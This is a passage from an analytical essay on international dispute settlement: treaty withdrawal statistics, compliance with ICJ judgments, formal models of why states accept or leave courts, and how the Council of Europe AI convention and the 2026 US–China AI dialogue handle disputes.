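| Clause inside a bilateral treaty | United States, sued by Iran in 2016 and 2018 | Ended the whole treaty on one year's notice. Both cases went on |
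| Compulsory system, judges appointed by consensus | United States, after repeated losses at the WTO | Stayed in the WTO and blocked appointments until the Appellate Body had no members |
| Compulsory system with listed exceptions | China, sued by the Philippines in 2013 | Stayed in the convention, refused to take part and rejected the award |
| Clause open to reservations | United States, on joining the Genocide Convention in 1988 | Excluded the clause from the start. Yugoslavia's case failed at once in 1999 |

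## What studies of many treaties and judgments show

Lawyers remember Avena, the Nicaragua case and the South China Sea award because the losing state resisted. They pay less attention to treaties nobody left and judgments governments quietly carried out, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often states leave or disobey. Several scholars have counted treaties, exits and judgments more systematically. Their figures suggest that states do not leave treaties readily, but are much less informative about what states do after losing in court, as the United States had by 2005.

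### How many treaties provide for disputes

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register of treaties, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (2007), she reported that only about half had any provision for settling disputes.

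Far fewer than half of treaties send disputes to a court. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book, dispute settlement provisions range from encouraging friendly negotiations to requiring adjudication. Guzman, in *The Cost of Credibility*, calls mandatory dispute settlement clauses the exception in international agreements. Of 186 bilateral sea boundary treaties signed between 1960 and 2008, 76 mention dispute settlement, and 56 of those name negotiation between the two governments as the preferred method.

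The share also varies by field. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements in Koremenos's sample have a provision on disputes. The share is about twice as high for human rights agreements.

To explain the variation, Koremenos needed to know what problem each agreement was meant to solve. In the method she describes in *The Continent of International Law* (2009), one set of coders answered more than 500 questions about each text. Koremenos and other trained researchers separately judged what had made cooperation difficult, using the agreement's substantive goals and the history between the governments. In a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait between them, for example, they found that each country could save money by letting its own industry pollute, and that neither could easily see what the other was discharging. Because the two jobs were separate,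 a coder who had noticed a court clause could not infer from it that the problem had been hard.

Agreements were more likely to have dispute provisions when the parties faced uncertainty, when each could gain by cheating while the others cooperated, or when a government might later be tempted to break a promise that had suited it when it was made. In related work on the same data, Koremenos found that states delegate dispute settlement to outsiders more often than any other function. They delegate more when an agreement has many parties or when the parties differ greatly, but the presence of a superpower makes no clear difference.

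This is good evidence that negotiators wanted such clauses to serve a practical purpose, because clauses added only for appearance would not track the difficulty of the problem. But it does not show whether the clauses worked. The coding also involves judgement, since researchers often had to infer the original problem decades later. The 2009 version of the sample had only 145 agreements, 25 of them on security, so a single agreement changes the security percentages by four points.

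The Consular Convention fits the pattern. A government often cannot tell whether another country's police are informing arrested foreigners of their right to contact their consulate, so the delegates of 1963 had good reason to want a court. Coders found this kind of uncertainty about behaviour in 52 per cent of human rights agreements and 1 per cent of economic ones.

### How many states accept the Court

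A little over a third of UN members have an optional-clause declaration in force, accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes in general. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

The Consular Protocol did somewhat worse, with 47 members in 2008, about 27 per cent of the Convention's parties. Of the 124 parties outside it, one had left and 123 had never joined, as Sweden's delegate had feared in 1963. These figures are a stronger argument against optional protocols than the American withdrawal is.

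Reservations have a similar effect, but only in some fields. In Koremenos's later sample, 1 per cent of economic agreements had reservations attached when they entered into force, compared with 32 per cent of human rights agreements. These figures leave out reservations by states that joined later, as the United States did with the Genocide Convention.

The Court has become busier despite low participation. States started 62 contentious cases in its first 45 years and 88 in the next 29, according to Vermeer and Akande, so the yearly average rose from about 1.4 to 3. Applicants that relied on earlier consent cited 158 separate grounds, of which 105 were treaties.

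General dispute-settlement treaties have become more important. In 16 of the 40 cases filed unilaterally from 2000 onwards, the applicant invoked such a treaty, as often as applicants invoked the optional clause. Vermeer and Akande attribute this largely to a run of Latin American cases under the Pact of Bogotá, so the increase reflects one region's practice more than a worldwide change.

### How often states leave

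Laurence Helfer, a law professor, made the first comprehensive count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties (Helfer 2005), using the records of the UN, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies. He found 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 (about 3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever had a member withdraw.

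In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used the UN's treaty register to study unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a treaty while the others remain bound. These were well under half of the 1,430 withdrawals in the data. In the rest, states left together or left an old treaty because a new one had replaced it.

| Count | Ratifications | Exits | Exits per 100 ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer, multilateral treaties, 1945–2004 | 32,021 | 1,547 | 4.8 |
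| Schmidt, all withdrawals, 1945–2010 | 74,255 | 1,430 | 1.9 |
| Schmidt, unilateral exits only, 1945–2010 | 74,255 | 572 | 0.8 |
| Consular Protocol, up to 2008 | 48 | 1 | 2.1 |

The two scholars' ratification totals differ by far more than six extra years can explain, so they must have counted differently, and the percentages are only rough. On either count, though, states have kept at least 95 per cent of their multilateral commitments.

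Helfer himself emphasised how often states withdraw. He found that since 1975 a state had left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days, whereas earlier writers had treated withdrawal as extraordinary. But many of those exits don't show a state escaping its obligations. Governments sometimes leave obsolete agreements, and ratifying certain revised labour conventions automatically ends a state's membership of the old version.

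Older treaties in Helfer's data were also much more likely than recent ones to have lost a member. Of the 265 that states concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, 37 (14 per cent) had lost at least one. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but part of the difference is surely that a treaty concluded in 2003 had hardly any time to lose members before his count ended.

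Both counts also miss some exits. Helfer left out withdrawals from treaties with no exit clause, so he would have excluded the American withdrawal from the Consular Protocol even if it had come a few months earlier, within his period. Schmidt could not observe states that stopped complying but never sent a letter. Exits from international organisations are even harder to count, because the organisations do not necessarily report them to any common register. A newer dataset, described by the United Nations University (2026), relies mainly on media reports to identify them.

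The last row of the table is based on a single exit among 48 states, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from almost zero to about 11 per cent. On this record, the Protocol could be either easier or harder to leave than an average treaty.

### Exit clauses and periods of notice

Most treaties let states withdraw. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of her sample. Escape clauses, which let a state set an obligation aside in certain circumstances without leaving the treaty, appeared in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or time limit.

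The Consular Protocol would belong with those 13. Judged by its text, it was among the hardest treaties to leave, yet the United States left it. A permissive exit clause therefore does not explain the withdrawal, although people cite the protocol as too easy to leave.

Other states have also left treaties that gave them no right to leave. Helfer recalls that the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and that Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations treated their absence as a pause in participation. The lack of an exit clause did not stop these states from leaving, but it may have made returning easier, because nobody had to admit that they had really left.

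The more common approach is to allow exit but slow it down. Helfer found that the usual clause lets a state leave if it gives advance notice, sometimes only after the treaty has been in force for some years. Very few clauses require the state to give reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception, and many of them also allow withdrawal only if extraordinary events threaten the state's supreme interests. The departing state decides for itself whether such events have occurred.

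*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied how long states must wait to leave a treaty after giving notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that a notice period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in that study, so roughly seven in ten require at least that much. Rice's 2005 letter gave no notice, which is unusual in treaty practice.

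### What leaving costs

Schmidt also tested whether other governments react to an exit. For each of 222 cases in which a state left a treaty by itself and was the first to leave, Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to the treaty. Schmidt counted how many other treaties each group later joined that the departing state already belonged to. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes trends that affect all states, such as a general fall in treaty-making.

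Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison group. Non-members did not pull back. Schmidt also reran the analysis with a false exit date two years before the real one and found no drop, so it is unlikely that relations were already deteriorating.

The effect is real but small. A typical treaty in the data has about 25 members. Over seven years, they would normally deposit 368 ratifications of treaties shared with the departing state, but after an exit they deposit 339. That is 29 fewer, or little more than one per member, and a government facing an unwelcome lawsuit might well accept that loss.

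It is also an average over exits from whole treaties. The United States left only a protocol, so other parties lost less than they would have if it had left the Convention too. Schmidt found that more prominent exits provoked a stronger reaction, and that only exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation in other fields. Few governments have left a security treaty, so there is little evidence of how others react. The data include 244 security treaties but only nine first exits from them, compared with 77 first exits from 396 human rights treaties.

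### Leaving after a defeat

An exit rate of one or two per cent contradicts the claim that states leave treaties whenever it suits them, but not the narrower claim, which people draw from Avena, that states leave when they lose in court. Most parties to a treaty are never sued under it, so their staying reveals little about how they would respond to losing.

The withdrawal rate should be measured among states that have lost a case. Under the two Vienna protocols, the ICJ has ruled against three states: Iran in 1980, the United States in 2001 and 2004, and Pakistan in 2019. One of the three, the United States, withdrew. Counted by judgment, one adverse ruling in four led to a withdrawal.

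Either figure is more than ten times the exit rate for the Protocol as a whole, but three states are far too few to support a general rule. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one in three runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. The American withdrawal from the Diplomatic Protocol in 2018 also complicates the count, because it followed the filing of a case rather than a defeat.

A larger study could, in principle, list every judgment against a state under any treaty clause and record whether that state withdrew within, say, five years. Helfer and Schmidt did not do this, and could not have done it with their sources, because treaty registers rarely record why a state left. The statistics so far support the conclusions that exits are rare and that losing a case probably raises the risk of exit, but they don't show by how much.

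### How often states carry out judgments

Scholars who have studied compliance with the ICJ's final judgments mostly rate it highly. Constanze Schulte (2004), Colter Paulson (2004) and Aloysius Llamzon (2008) concluded that outright non-compliance was rare. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply?*, reached a similar view after examining judgments since the Nicaragua case and the influences on the losing states, such as pressure from other governments.

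Paulson's study makes the Court's compliance record look a little better because it starts with judgments from 1987. It therefore leaves out the best-known act of defiance, the United States' refusal to pay after losing to Nicaragua in 1986.

The clearest figures come from *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, which covers 29 decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. States complied with 25 of them, or 86 per cent, complied with three more after an appeal, and failed to comply with one. Democracy does not explain the result, since the parties eventually complied in all nine disputes between two non-democracies, and the single failure was in a dispute between two democracies.

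These numbers are encouraging, but they are a poor guide to the rate in cases like Avena. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued in 2004 that the Court is most useful where both sides mainly need an agreed answer. In many border disputes, the two governments may prefer different lines, but both would rather have a settled one than keep patrolling a disputed river, and oil companies will not drill where ownership is in doubt. A judgment on consular rights offers the losing state no such benefit. The state has to change what its police and courts do, mostly for the benefit of foreigners.

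The results also depend on what a researcher counts as compliance. The 51 prisoners covered by the Avena judgment met very different fates. A researcher who asks whether the United States did what the Court ordered would record a failure, but one who accepts partial or late performance might record something between failure and success. A researcher who asks only whether the dispute ended would even count the Nicaragua case as a success, because Nicaragua eventually dropped its claim.

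Studies of final judgments also leave out interim orders, so they don't cover the executions of Breard and Walter LaGrand. Interim orders should be counted separately because they often require a government to stop something immediately, at the height of a dispute. A dataset from Leiden University, *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ*, records how states responded to these orders from 1947 to 2023. Its compiler used it to study whether the ruling in *LaGrand* that such orders are binding affected compliance.

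Most of the favourable findings predate the Court's recent cases about major wars. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, describe compliance as under growing pressure as states increasingly turn to the Court over conflicts such as those in Gaza and Ukraine. They add that the Security Council has never enforced an ICJ judgment and most likely never will. A lower compliance rate in the 2020s would not necessarily mean that the Court had become weaker, since states may be bringing it harder cases.

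### Whether compulsory jurisdiction makes courts less effective

In 2005, the law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo offered the most direct statistical argument against compulsory jurisdiction. They compared international tribunals from nineteenth-century arbitration onwards to see whether more independent ones were more effective. They counted arbitrators whom two governments pick for one dispute as dependent on those governments, and a court with permanent judges and compulsory jurisdiction as independent. They judged effectiveness largely by whether states obeyed the tribunal and how often they used it.

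They concluded that judges' independence did not help international courts and probably hurt them. They argued that judges whom the parties cannot control may decide according to their own ideals or the interests of other countries, and that governments will then ignore the judgments or stop bringing cases. The ICJ's record seemed to fit this argument, since states had complied more reliably when both had agreed to submit a dispute than when one had sued the other under earlier consent. Paulson had also found that states willing to appear before the Court tended to be willing to comply with its judgments.

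The American complaints about the judges after Nicaragua and Avena give this argument some support.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter objected the same year that Posner and Yoo had set aside the European courts, which are independent and widely obeyed, because they considered Europe's political integration a special case. They also argued that one cannot compare compliance rates across tribunals that hear different kinds of disputes. They pointed out that governments kept creating independent courts, which would be strange if such courts served them badly.

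Leaving out Europe's courts, the most successful examples, biases the comparison, but those courts can rely on national judges to apply their rulings, and the ICJ usually cannot, as Medellín's case showed. The popularity of independent courts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them are quite different from a court in which one government sues another. By the early 2010s there were at least 24 permanent international courts, and about four-fifths had broad compulsory jurisdiction, but 84 per cent also allowed somebody other than a state, such as an individual or an international commission, to start a case.

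Helfer and Slaughter's objection to comparing compliance rates is by far the strongest part of their reply. Two governments that go to court together have already agreed that they want a judge to decide, and each has presumably considered whether it could live with losing. A government sued under a clause it accepted decades ago may not have done so. Compliance would therefore likely be better in the joint cases even if judges had exactly the same influence in the others.

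### Selection bias in numbers

Suppose 100 states each break a treaty. Thirty would put things right as soon as anyone complained, with or without a court. The other 70, the resisters, would do nothing if left alone, but a court judgment would persuade 20 of them to comply.

If the court's jurisdiction is optional, all 30 willing states accept it because they have little to fear, but only seven of the resisters do. Compulsory jurisdiction binds all 100 states.

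| | Optional system | Compulsory system |
|---|---|---|
| States that face a judgment | 37 | 100 |
| Would have complied anyway | 30 | 30 |
| Comply because of the judgment | 2 | 20 |
| Do not comply | 5 | 50 |
| Compliance rate | 86% | 50% |

The compulsory court changed the behaviour of ten times as many states as the optional court, but it looks far less successful because its compliance rate is 50 per cent, against 86 per cent for the optional court. The two courts' judgments are equally persuasive, and the rates differ only because the mix of defendants does.

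Posner and Yoo's comparison cannot distinguish this situation from one in which compulsory jurisdiction makes judges less effective, because compliance under compulsory jurisdiction would be lower in both. The more optimistic studies have the same problem, since a high compliance rate may mean only that the states in the sample were going to comply anyway. To measure a court's effect, a researcher needs to know what the same states would have done without a judgment, and a compliance rate does not show that.

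The example favors compulsory courts by assuming that every state remains bound. If many of the 50 states that refused to comply then left the treaty, or never joined because they expected to be sued, some of the advantage would disappear.

States also select which disputes to bring. As *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports, the legal scholar Yuval Shany doubts that simple compliance rates are enough, because governments may take only easily resolved cases to court. But studying only judgments can also lead researchers to underestimate what a court has achieved. Governments settle many easy disputes by negotiation, sometimes because a lawsuit is possible, and a count of judgments leaves out those successes.

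Withdrawal distorts the record in a similar way. If the remaining parties to the Consular Protocol obey the Court more often than the United States did, the Protocol's compliance rate will rise simply because the United States has left.

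## Why states accept courts and why they leave: the models

Several scholars have tried to work out, from assumptions about what governments want, how states would have behaved under a different treaty, which counts of past exits cannot show. In their models, a right to leave can weaken a treaty or make it possible, depending on how much each state values the treaty and how often it expects to be sued.

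### What a court costs the states that accept it

Of 100 treaties that Guzman examined in the UN Treaty Series, only 20 required the parties to accept binding settlement by a third party, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties. One might have expected nearly all 100 to require it, because governments that sign a treaty presumably want the other parties to keep it, and a court gives those parties more reason to comply.

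Guzman rejects two common explanations for why states resist courts. The first is that governments want to keep control of their negotiations. He replies that a court does not stop them negotiating, and that 35 to 40 per cent of cases filed at the WTO settled before reaching a panel. The second is that governments are afraid of losing, but a state that might lose under a clause might also win under it. A later formal model, in *Strengthening International Courts and the Early Settlement of Disputes*, casts some doubt on his first reply, because it implies that stronger courts lead states to reveal less before trial and to settle less often.

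Guzman's own explanation is about reputation. Damages awarded by a domestic court go from the loser to the winner, but a state found in breach by an international court loses some of its reputation for keeping promises, with no equivalent gain for the winner. A court therefore prevents some breaches, but each breach that still happens leaves the two states jointly worse off than they would have been without a court.

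In the model, two states decide whether to have a court when they sign the treaty, before they know how tempting a breach will be. Guzman assumes that each is rational and acts as a single decision-maker. Slightly rearranged, his condition for a state to want the court is:

qP + a + q(1 − f)L > f[(1 − p − q)R + qN]

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Value to each state when both comply | 10 |
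| N | Gain from breaking the treaty while the other complies | 20 |
| L | Loss when the other state breaks it | 10 |
| R | Reputation a state loses when the court finds it in breach | 20 |
| a | Reputation a state gains by accepting the court | 1 |
| p | Chance that both comply without a court | 0.6 |
| q | Amount by which the court raises that chance | 0.2 |
| f | Chance that this state is to blame for any given breach | Varies |

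The left side is the sum of a state's gains from the court, which are more cooperation, a better reputation, and fewer breaches by the other state. The right side is what the state loses under the court when it is itself in breach. With these invented values, a state wants the court only if it expects to commit fewer than half of the breaches. A state that expects to commit a fifth gains 3 from the court, and one that expects to commit four-fifths loses 3. Both states have to agree, so when one expects to commit most of the breaches, they tend to end up without a court unless one can compensate the other.

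The model also explains why courts are rare where the stakes are high. If a government cares enough about an issue, the threat to its reputation will hardly change what it does, so q is small. If q falls from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example, even the state that expects to commit only a fifth of the breaches refuses the court.

Guzman counts a ruling that goes further than the parties intended as a mistake by the court, which is close to what the State Department said about Avena. But his equations treat the court's mistakes as random. The court sometimes blames an innocent state and sometimes clears a guilty one, so a state that is usually at fault gains from the mistakes. The United States complained that the judges' errors all ran in one direction, which the equations do not cover.

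The assumption that a state is a single decision-maker is a bigger problem for the model. In the consular cases, a threat to the country's reputation would have done little to change how local police and state courts behaved. Guzman could reply that q was simply small, but the model would then imply that the United States had less reason to accept the court, unless it expected other countries to commit most of the breaches.

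### High compliance with easy promises

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment. These scholars, whom they call the managerial school, blamed most failures to comply on ambiguous texts, weak administration, or social and economic change. They recommended better dispute settlement, technical help and more openness instead of sanctions.

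Downs and his co-authors compare inferring from high treaty compliance that enforcement is unnecessary to the reasoning of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that these orchestras now play easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and a government that expects no enforcement will mostly sign treaties that require little of it.

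"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In its model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. Each is better off if both cut tariffs, but better off still if it cheats while the other complies. The only deterrent is that the other state will then drop the agreement for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but no cut larger than about 37 per cent will hold, even if the punishment lasts forever.

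The history of arms control gives them some support. SALT II would have let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what they were already planning. In trade, governments agreed to deeper commitments and stronger enforcement together when the WTO replaced an older system that had authorised sanctions only once.

The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s look deep but had no enforcement provisions, including one that cut nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have differed less than they seem to from what would have happened anyway. They may be right, but if a scholar can relabel any successful treaty without enforcement as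 shallow by changing the guess about what would have happened, no evidence can count against the theory.

In the model, the other parties to a treaty punish violations, which the ICJ cannot do itself. A clause giving the Court jurisdiction therefore supports a deep treaty only if a ruling makes other governments more willing to respond to a violation. Under the Consular Convention, the obvious response in kind would be to keep American consuls away from Americans in foreign jails, which few democracies would want to do.

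A court can also make a treaty deeper by increasing what it demands of states after they have joined. Telling an arrested foreigner that he may contact his consulate is easy, but the Avena judgment required the United States to reopen convictions years later, which is much harder, and added no means of enforcement. On this reasoning, a state is more likely to leave when judges increase what a treaty demands and enforcement stays the same.

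### Paying to break a rule for a while

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask whether a treaty would last longer if it let states break a rule temporarily, as most trade agreements do. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a government could restrict imports that were seriously harming one of its industries, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent restrictions from them.

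In their model, two identical countries trade over many periods. In each period, domestic firms press their government for protection, and neither government knows how strong that pressure will be in future. Without an escape clause, each country cooperates until the other cheats and then retaliates forever, so one period of strong pressure can destroy the agreement.

Under an escape clause, a government breaks a rule only when it would gain more than the penalty takes away. It breaks the rule for one period, pays the penalty and returns to compliance, and the other country does not retaliate. The penalty must be low enough that the government would not rather quit for good. If it is too low, though, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. Nobody has to force a government to pay, because paying shows that it means to come back. The institution only has to check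 that the government has paid and tell the others.

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that, when politicians are unsure about future pressure at home, there is an agreement with an escape clause that leaves both countries at least as well off as one without. It should also be easier to negotiate, since neither government is permanently bound by every term it accepts.

Practice under the trade agreement did not follow the model for long. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports Pelc's research on the main escape clause, which governments used 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Compensation and retaliation became steadily rarer until they hardly mattered. Instead, a requirement to prove that the circumstances justified an exception limited abuse. Other countries could challenge that justification before the trade body's panels, as they did when the United States imposed emergency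 steel tariffs in 2002. The escape clause therefore came to depend on judges, not just the record-keeper that the model required.

The Consular Protocol had no escape clause that would have let the United States suspend the Court's jurisdiction over death-penalty cases for five years in return for some concession to Mexico. The United States could either accept further similar cases or try to leave the Protocol altogether. A temporary suspension might have kept it in, though a government that expected to keep losing would have wanted to renew the suspension each time it expired.

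### Exit as insurance

A state that uses an escape clause remains a party to the treaty, but one that withdraws does not. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares the right to withdraw to an insurance policy against a treaty that turns out badly. Like Quigley, he expects this right to attract more members. It may also let them accept deeper commitments than they would if they could never leave.

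The insurance that an exit clause provides has drawbacks. Some governments will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Others will put less effort into carrying out a treaty if they think their partners may soon leave. A strict exit rule keeps out states that were never serious about complying, while a loose one lets states leave that would otherwise stay and habitually break the rules. Helfer doubts that negotiators can calculate the best balance between the two, which he thinks varies with the problem and with the number and power of the parties. Finke expects governments considering limits on AI to want a plausible way out too.

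Leaving a treaty also differs from breaking it while remaining a member. A state that withdraws according to the rules acts lawfully and in public, so the other members have no right to retaliate by breaking their own obligations. They can still exclude it from the benefits of membership. A state that leaves only a protocol keeps the benefits of the main treaty, which helps to explain why it loses so little by leaving.

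Helfer's theory of exit as insurance fits the Consular Protocol poorly, because a right to leave can persuade a government to join only if the government knows it has that right. The Protocol has no exit clause, and the states that joined may have assumed they could leave or may not have thought about it. The freedom to stay out of the Protocol clearly attracted members to the Convention, but that is a different kind of flexibility.

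### Three states and one court

The models have conflicting implications. A court built into a treaty binds a larger share of its members but may leave it with fewer of them, while a court that states can refuse may bind only those with little to fear from it. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

States A, B and C value a treaty at 10, 6 and 3. Being under the court is worth +1 to A and −5 each to B and C. Each letter stands for several states with the same interests, since a state alone in a protocol would have nobody to sue. Later, an adverse ruling lowers the value of being under the court by 4 for every state.

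| | Court in an optional protocol | Court built into the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | All three join the treaty. Only A accepts the court | A (11) and B (1) join. C stays out (−2) |
| After the ruling | A leaves the court, now worth −3 to it, and keeps the treaty (10) | A stays (7). B leaves the whole treaty (−3) |
| Final result | Three states in the treaty, none under the court | One state in the treaty, and under the court |

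Building the court into the treaty keeps A under the court's jurisdiction but loses B and C as members. That may be a good choice if A is the only state able to do serious harm, but it is a bad one if the treaty works only when every state belongs.

The example favours the optional design by assuming that each state places a fixed value on the treaty. A might value the treaty more if the court made B comply better. Before the ruling, the optional design is worth 20 to the three states together and the built-in design 12, so better compliance would have to add 8 to close the gap. That is possible, but it is a large gain to expect from a court that cannot enforce its judgments.

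Now suppose that a state loses something by leaving, such as trust. If that loss exceeds 3, A still accepts the optional court after the ruling, and B stays in the treaty under the built-in design. A larger loss can therefore keep states in, but governments can foresee this before they join, and it may deter them from joining.

In a two-round version of the built-in design, the ruling can come only in the second round. If B can leave freely, it always gains by joining. If it can never leave, it gains by joining only if it thinks the chance of an adverse ruling is below one half. At a chance of 60 per cent, B will join only if the exit cost is no more than about 2.3, but keeping B in after an adverse ruling requires an exit cost of 3, so no exit cost achieves both. A faces the same choice about the optional court, which is also worth 1 to it before the ruling and −3 after.

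### The United States in 1969 and in 2005

The example can also show why a state might change its mind about a court. Suppose that a state gains 4 from each case it brings and loses 6 from each case it has to defend. The court is then worth an average of +1 per case to a state that expects to be the claimant 70 per cent of the time, like A, and −5 to states that expect to be the claimant only 10 per cent of the time, like B and C. A state breaks even at 60 per cent.

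The United States of 1969 looks like A, since it valued the Convention highly and expected to bring most of the cases. By 2005 it had brought one case under the Consular Protocol, against Iran, and had been sued in three. If its government expected that ratio to continue, the court was worth −3.5 to the United States. It also had little to lose by leaving, because it kept the Convention.

The same sum after the LaGrand case, with one case as claimant and two as respondent, gives about −2.7. If the penalty for leaving had been 3, the United States would have stayed in 2001 and left after Avena, as it did. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because the payoffs and the penalty could be adjusted to match almost any history. The sum also treats every case as equally burdensome, although Avena was a much heavier burden than LaGrand. The change in the American position from claimant to respondent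 does not depend on the numbers.

If the court had been built into the Convention, a state that valued the Convention at 10 would have stayed in 2005, because it still had 6.5 to gain. But the example covers only whether a state remains a member. A state that stays because it would lose too much by leaving may resist in other ways, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

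Guzman points out that nobody can force a state to obey a ruling, so a ruling can never harm a state more than ignoring it would. If the United States could have ignored the Court without consequence, it would have had no reason to leave the Protocol. Iran ignored the judgment against it in the hostages case and stayed in the Protocol. The American withdrawal therefore suggests that the government expected further judgments to harm it, whether abroad or in its own courts, where Medellín's case was still pending.

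## What existing AI instruments and draft AI treaties say about disputes

Governments have not accepted compulsory jurisdiction over AI disputes of the kind the United States gave up in 2005. The first international AI treaty leaves disputes to negotiation, and the understandings that governments reached in 2026 do not seem to be treaties. The most detailed draft of a stricter agreement would have a council of governments decide disputes and would let members use force against a state they believe is building a dangerous system.

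### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights and democracy. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). States that join promise to keep activities involving AI consistent with all three.

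Under Article 29, states that disagree over what the convention means or how to apply it must seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which may include the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the members. They could choose arbitration or the ICJ, but both sides would have to agree after the dispute had begun, much as Argentina had wanted for the consular treaty in 1963.

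Some signatories, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, have made optional-clause declarations, so one of them might still be able to sue another at the ICJ over the AI convention. But the defendant would have a decent objection, because many declarations exclude disputes that the parties have agreed to settle by another method, and Article 29 looks like such an agreement.

Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so the EU could not use the Court even with the other side's consent. Yet the EU is the only signatory known to have ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. A future AI agreement that includes the EU will need some other body for disputes involving it, such as the arbitration tribunals available under the law of the sea convention.

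In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force, although some websites report that the convention is already in force. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe states, have ratified it. The United States signed in 2024. China has not signed, and because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only if the parties unanimously invited it once the convention was in force.

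Unlike the Genocide Convention, the AI convention has no court clause to exclude. Article 34 allows only one reservation, which lets a federal government limit its obligations to those that fit the division of powers between it and its constituent states. The convention still binds the central government. Where a matter belongs to the constituent states, the central government must inform them of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

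This reservation is directly relevant to the United States' trouble with Avena. If the Consular Convention had contained a similar clause and the United States had used it, the federal government could perhaps have told Mexico that it had encouraged Texas to notify arrested foreigners and owed nothing more. That might have kept the United States in the Protocol, but foreigners in American jails would have lost much of what the Convention promised them.

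Article 35 of the AI convention lets a party withdraw at any time without giving reasons. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a notice that arrived on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. That is quicker than most treaties allow. But states have little reason to leave, because Article 29 gives nobody a way to obtain a ruling against them. Even if the convention keeps all its members for decades, that will be little evidence of whether they would have stayed if a court could rule against them.

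The convention also leaves out most of what a stricter AI agreement would regulate. National defence is outside its scope, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore have little application during most of the time a company spends training a very powerful model.

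Within those limits, compliance depends on reports and national oversight. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent national body to oversee compliance. Parties may choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, in the EU's case mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". If another party thought those measures inadequate, it could raise the matter with Ukraine or at the Conference but could not get a binding decision.

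Article 29 is evidence, but not proof, that governments will not accept a court for AI. Fifteen of the AI convention's 21 signatories are Council of Europe states that already answer to the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can sue them over many of the same rights, so they had less need of another court. But the convention makes fairly modest demands, mostly on friendly democracies. The American delegate of 1963 had expected a court to be easiest to accept in a treaty like that, and the drafters still did not include one.

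### The US–China channel, the Paris Call and the UN

After President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

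In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

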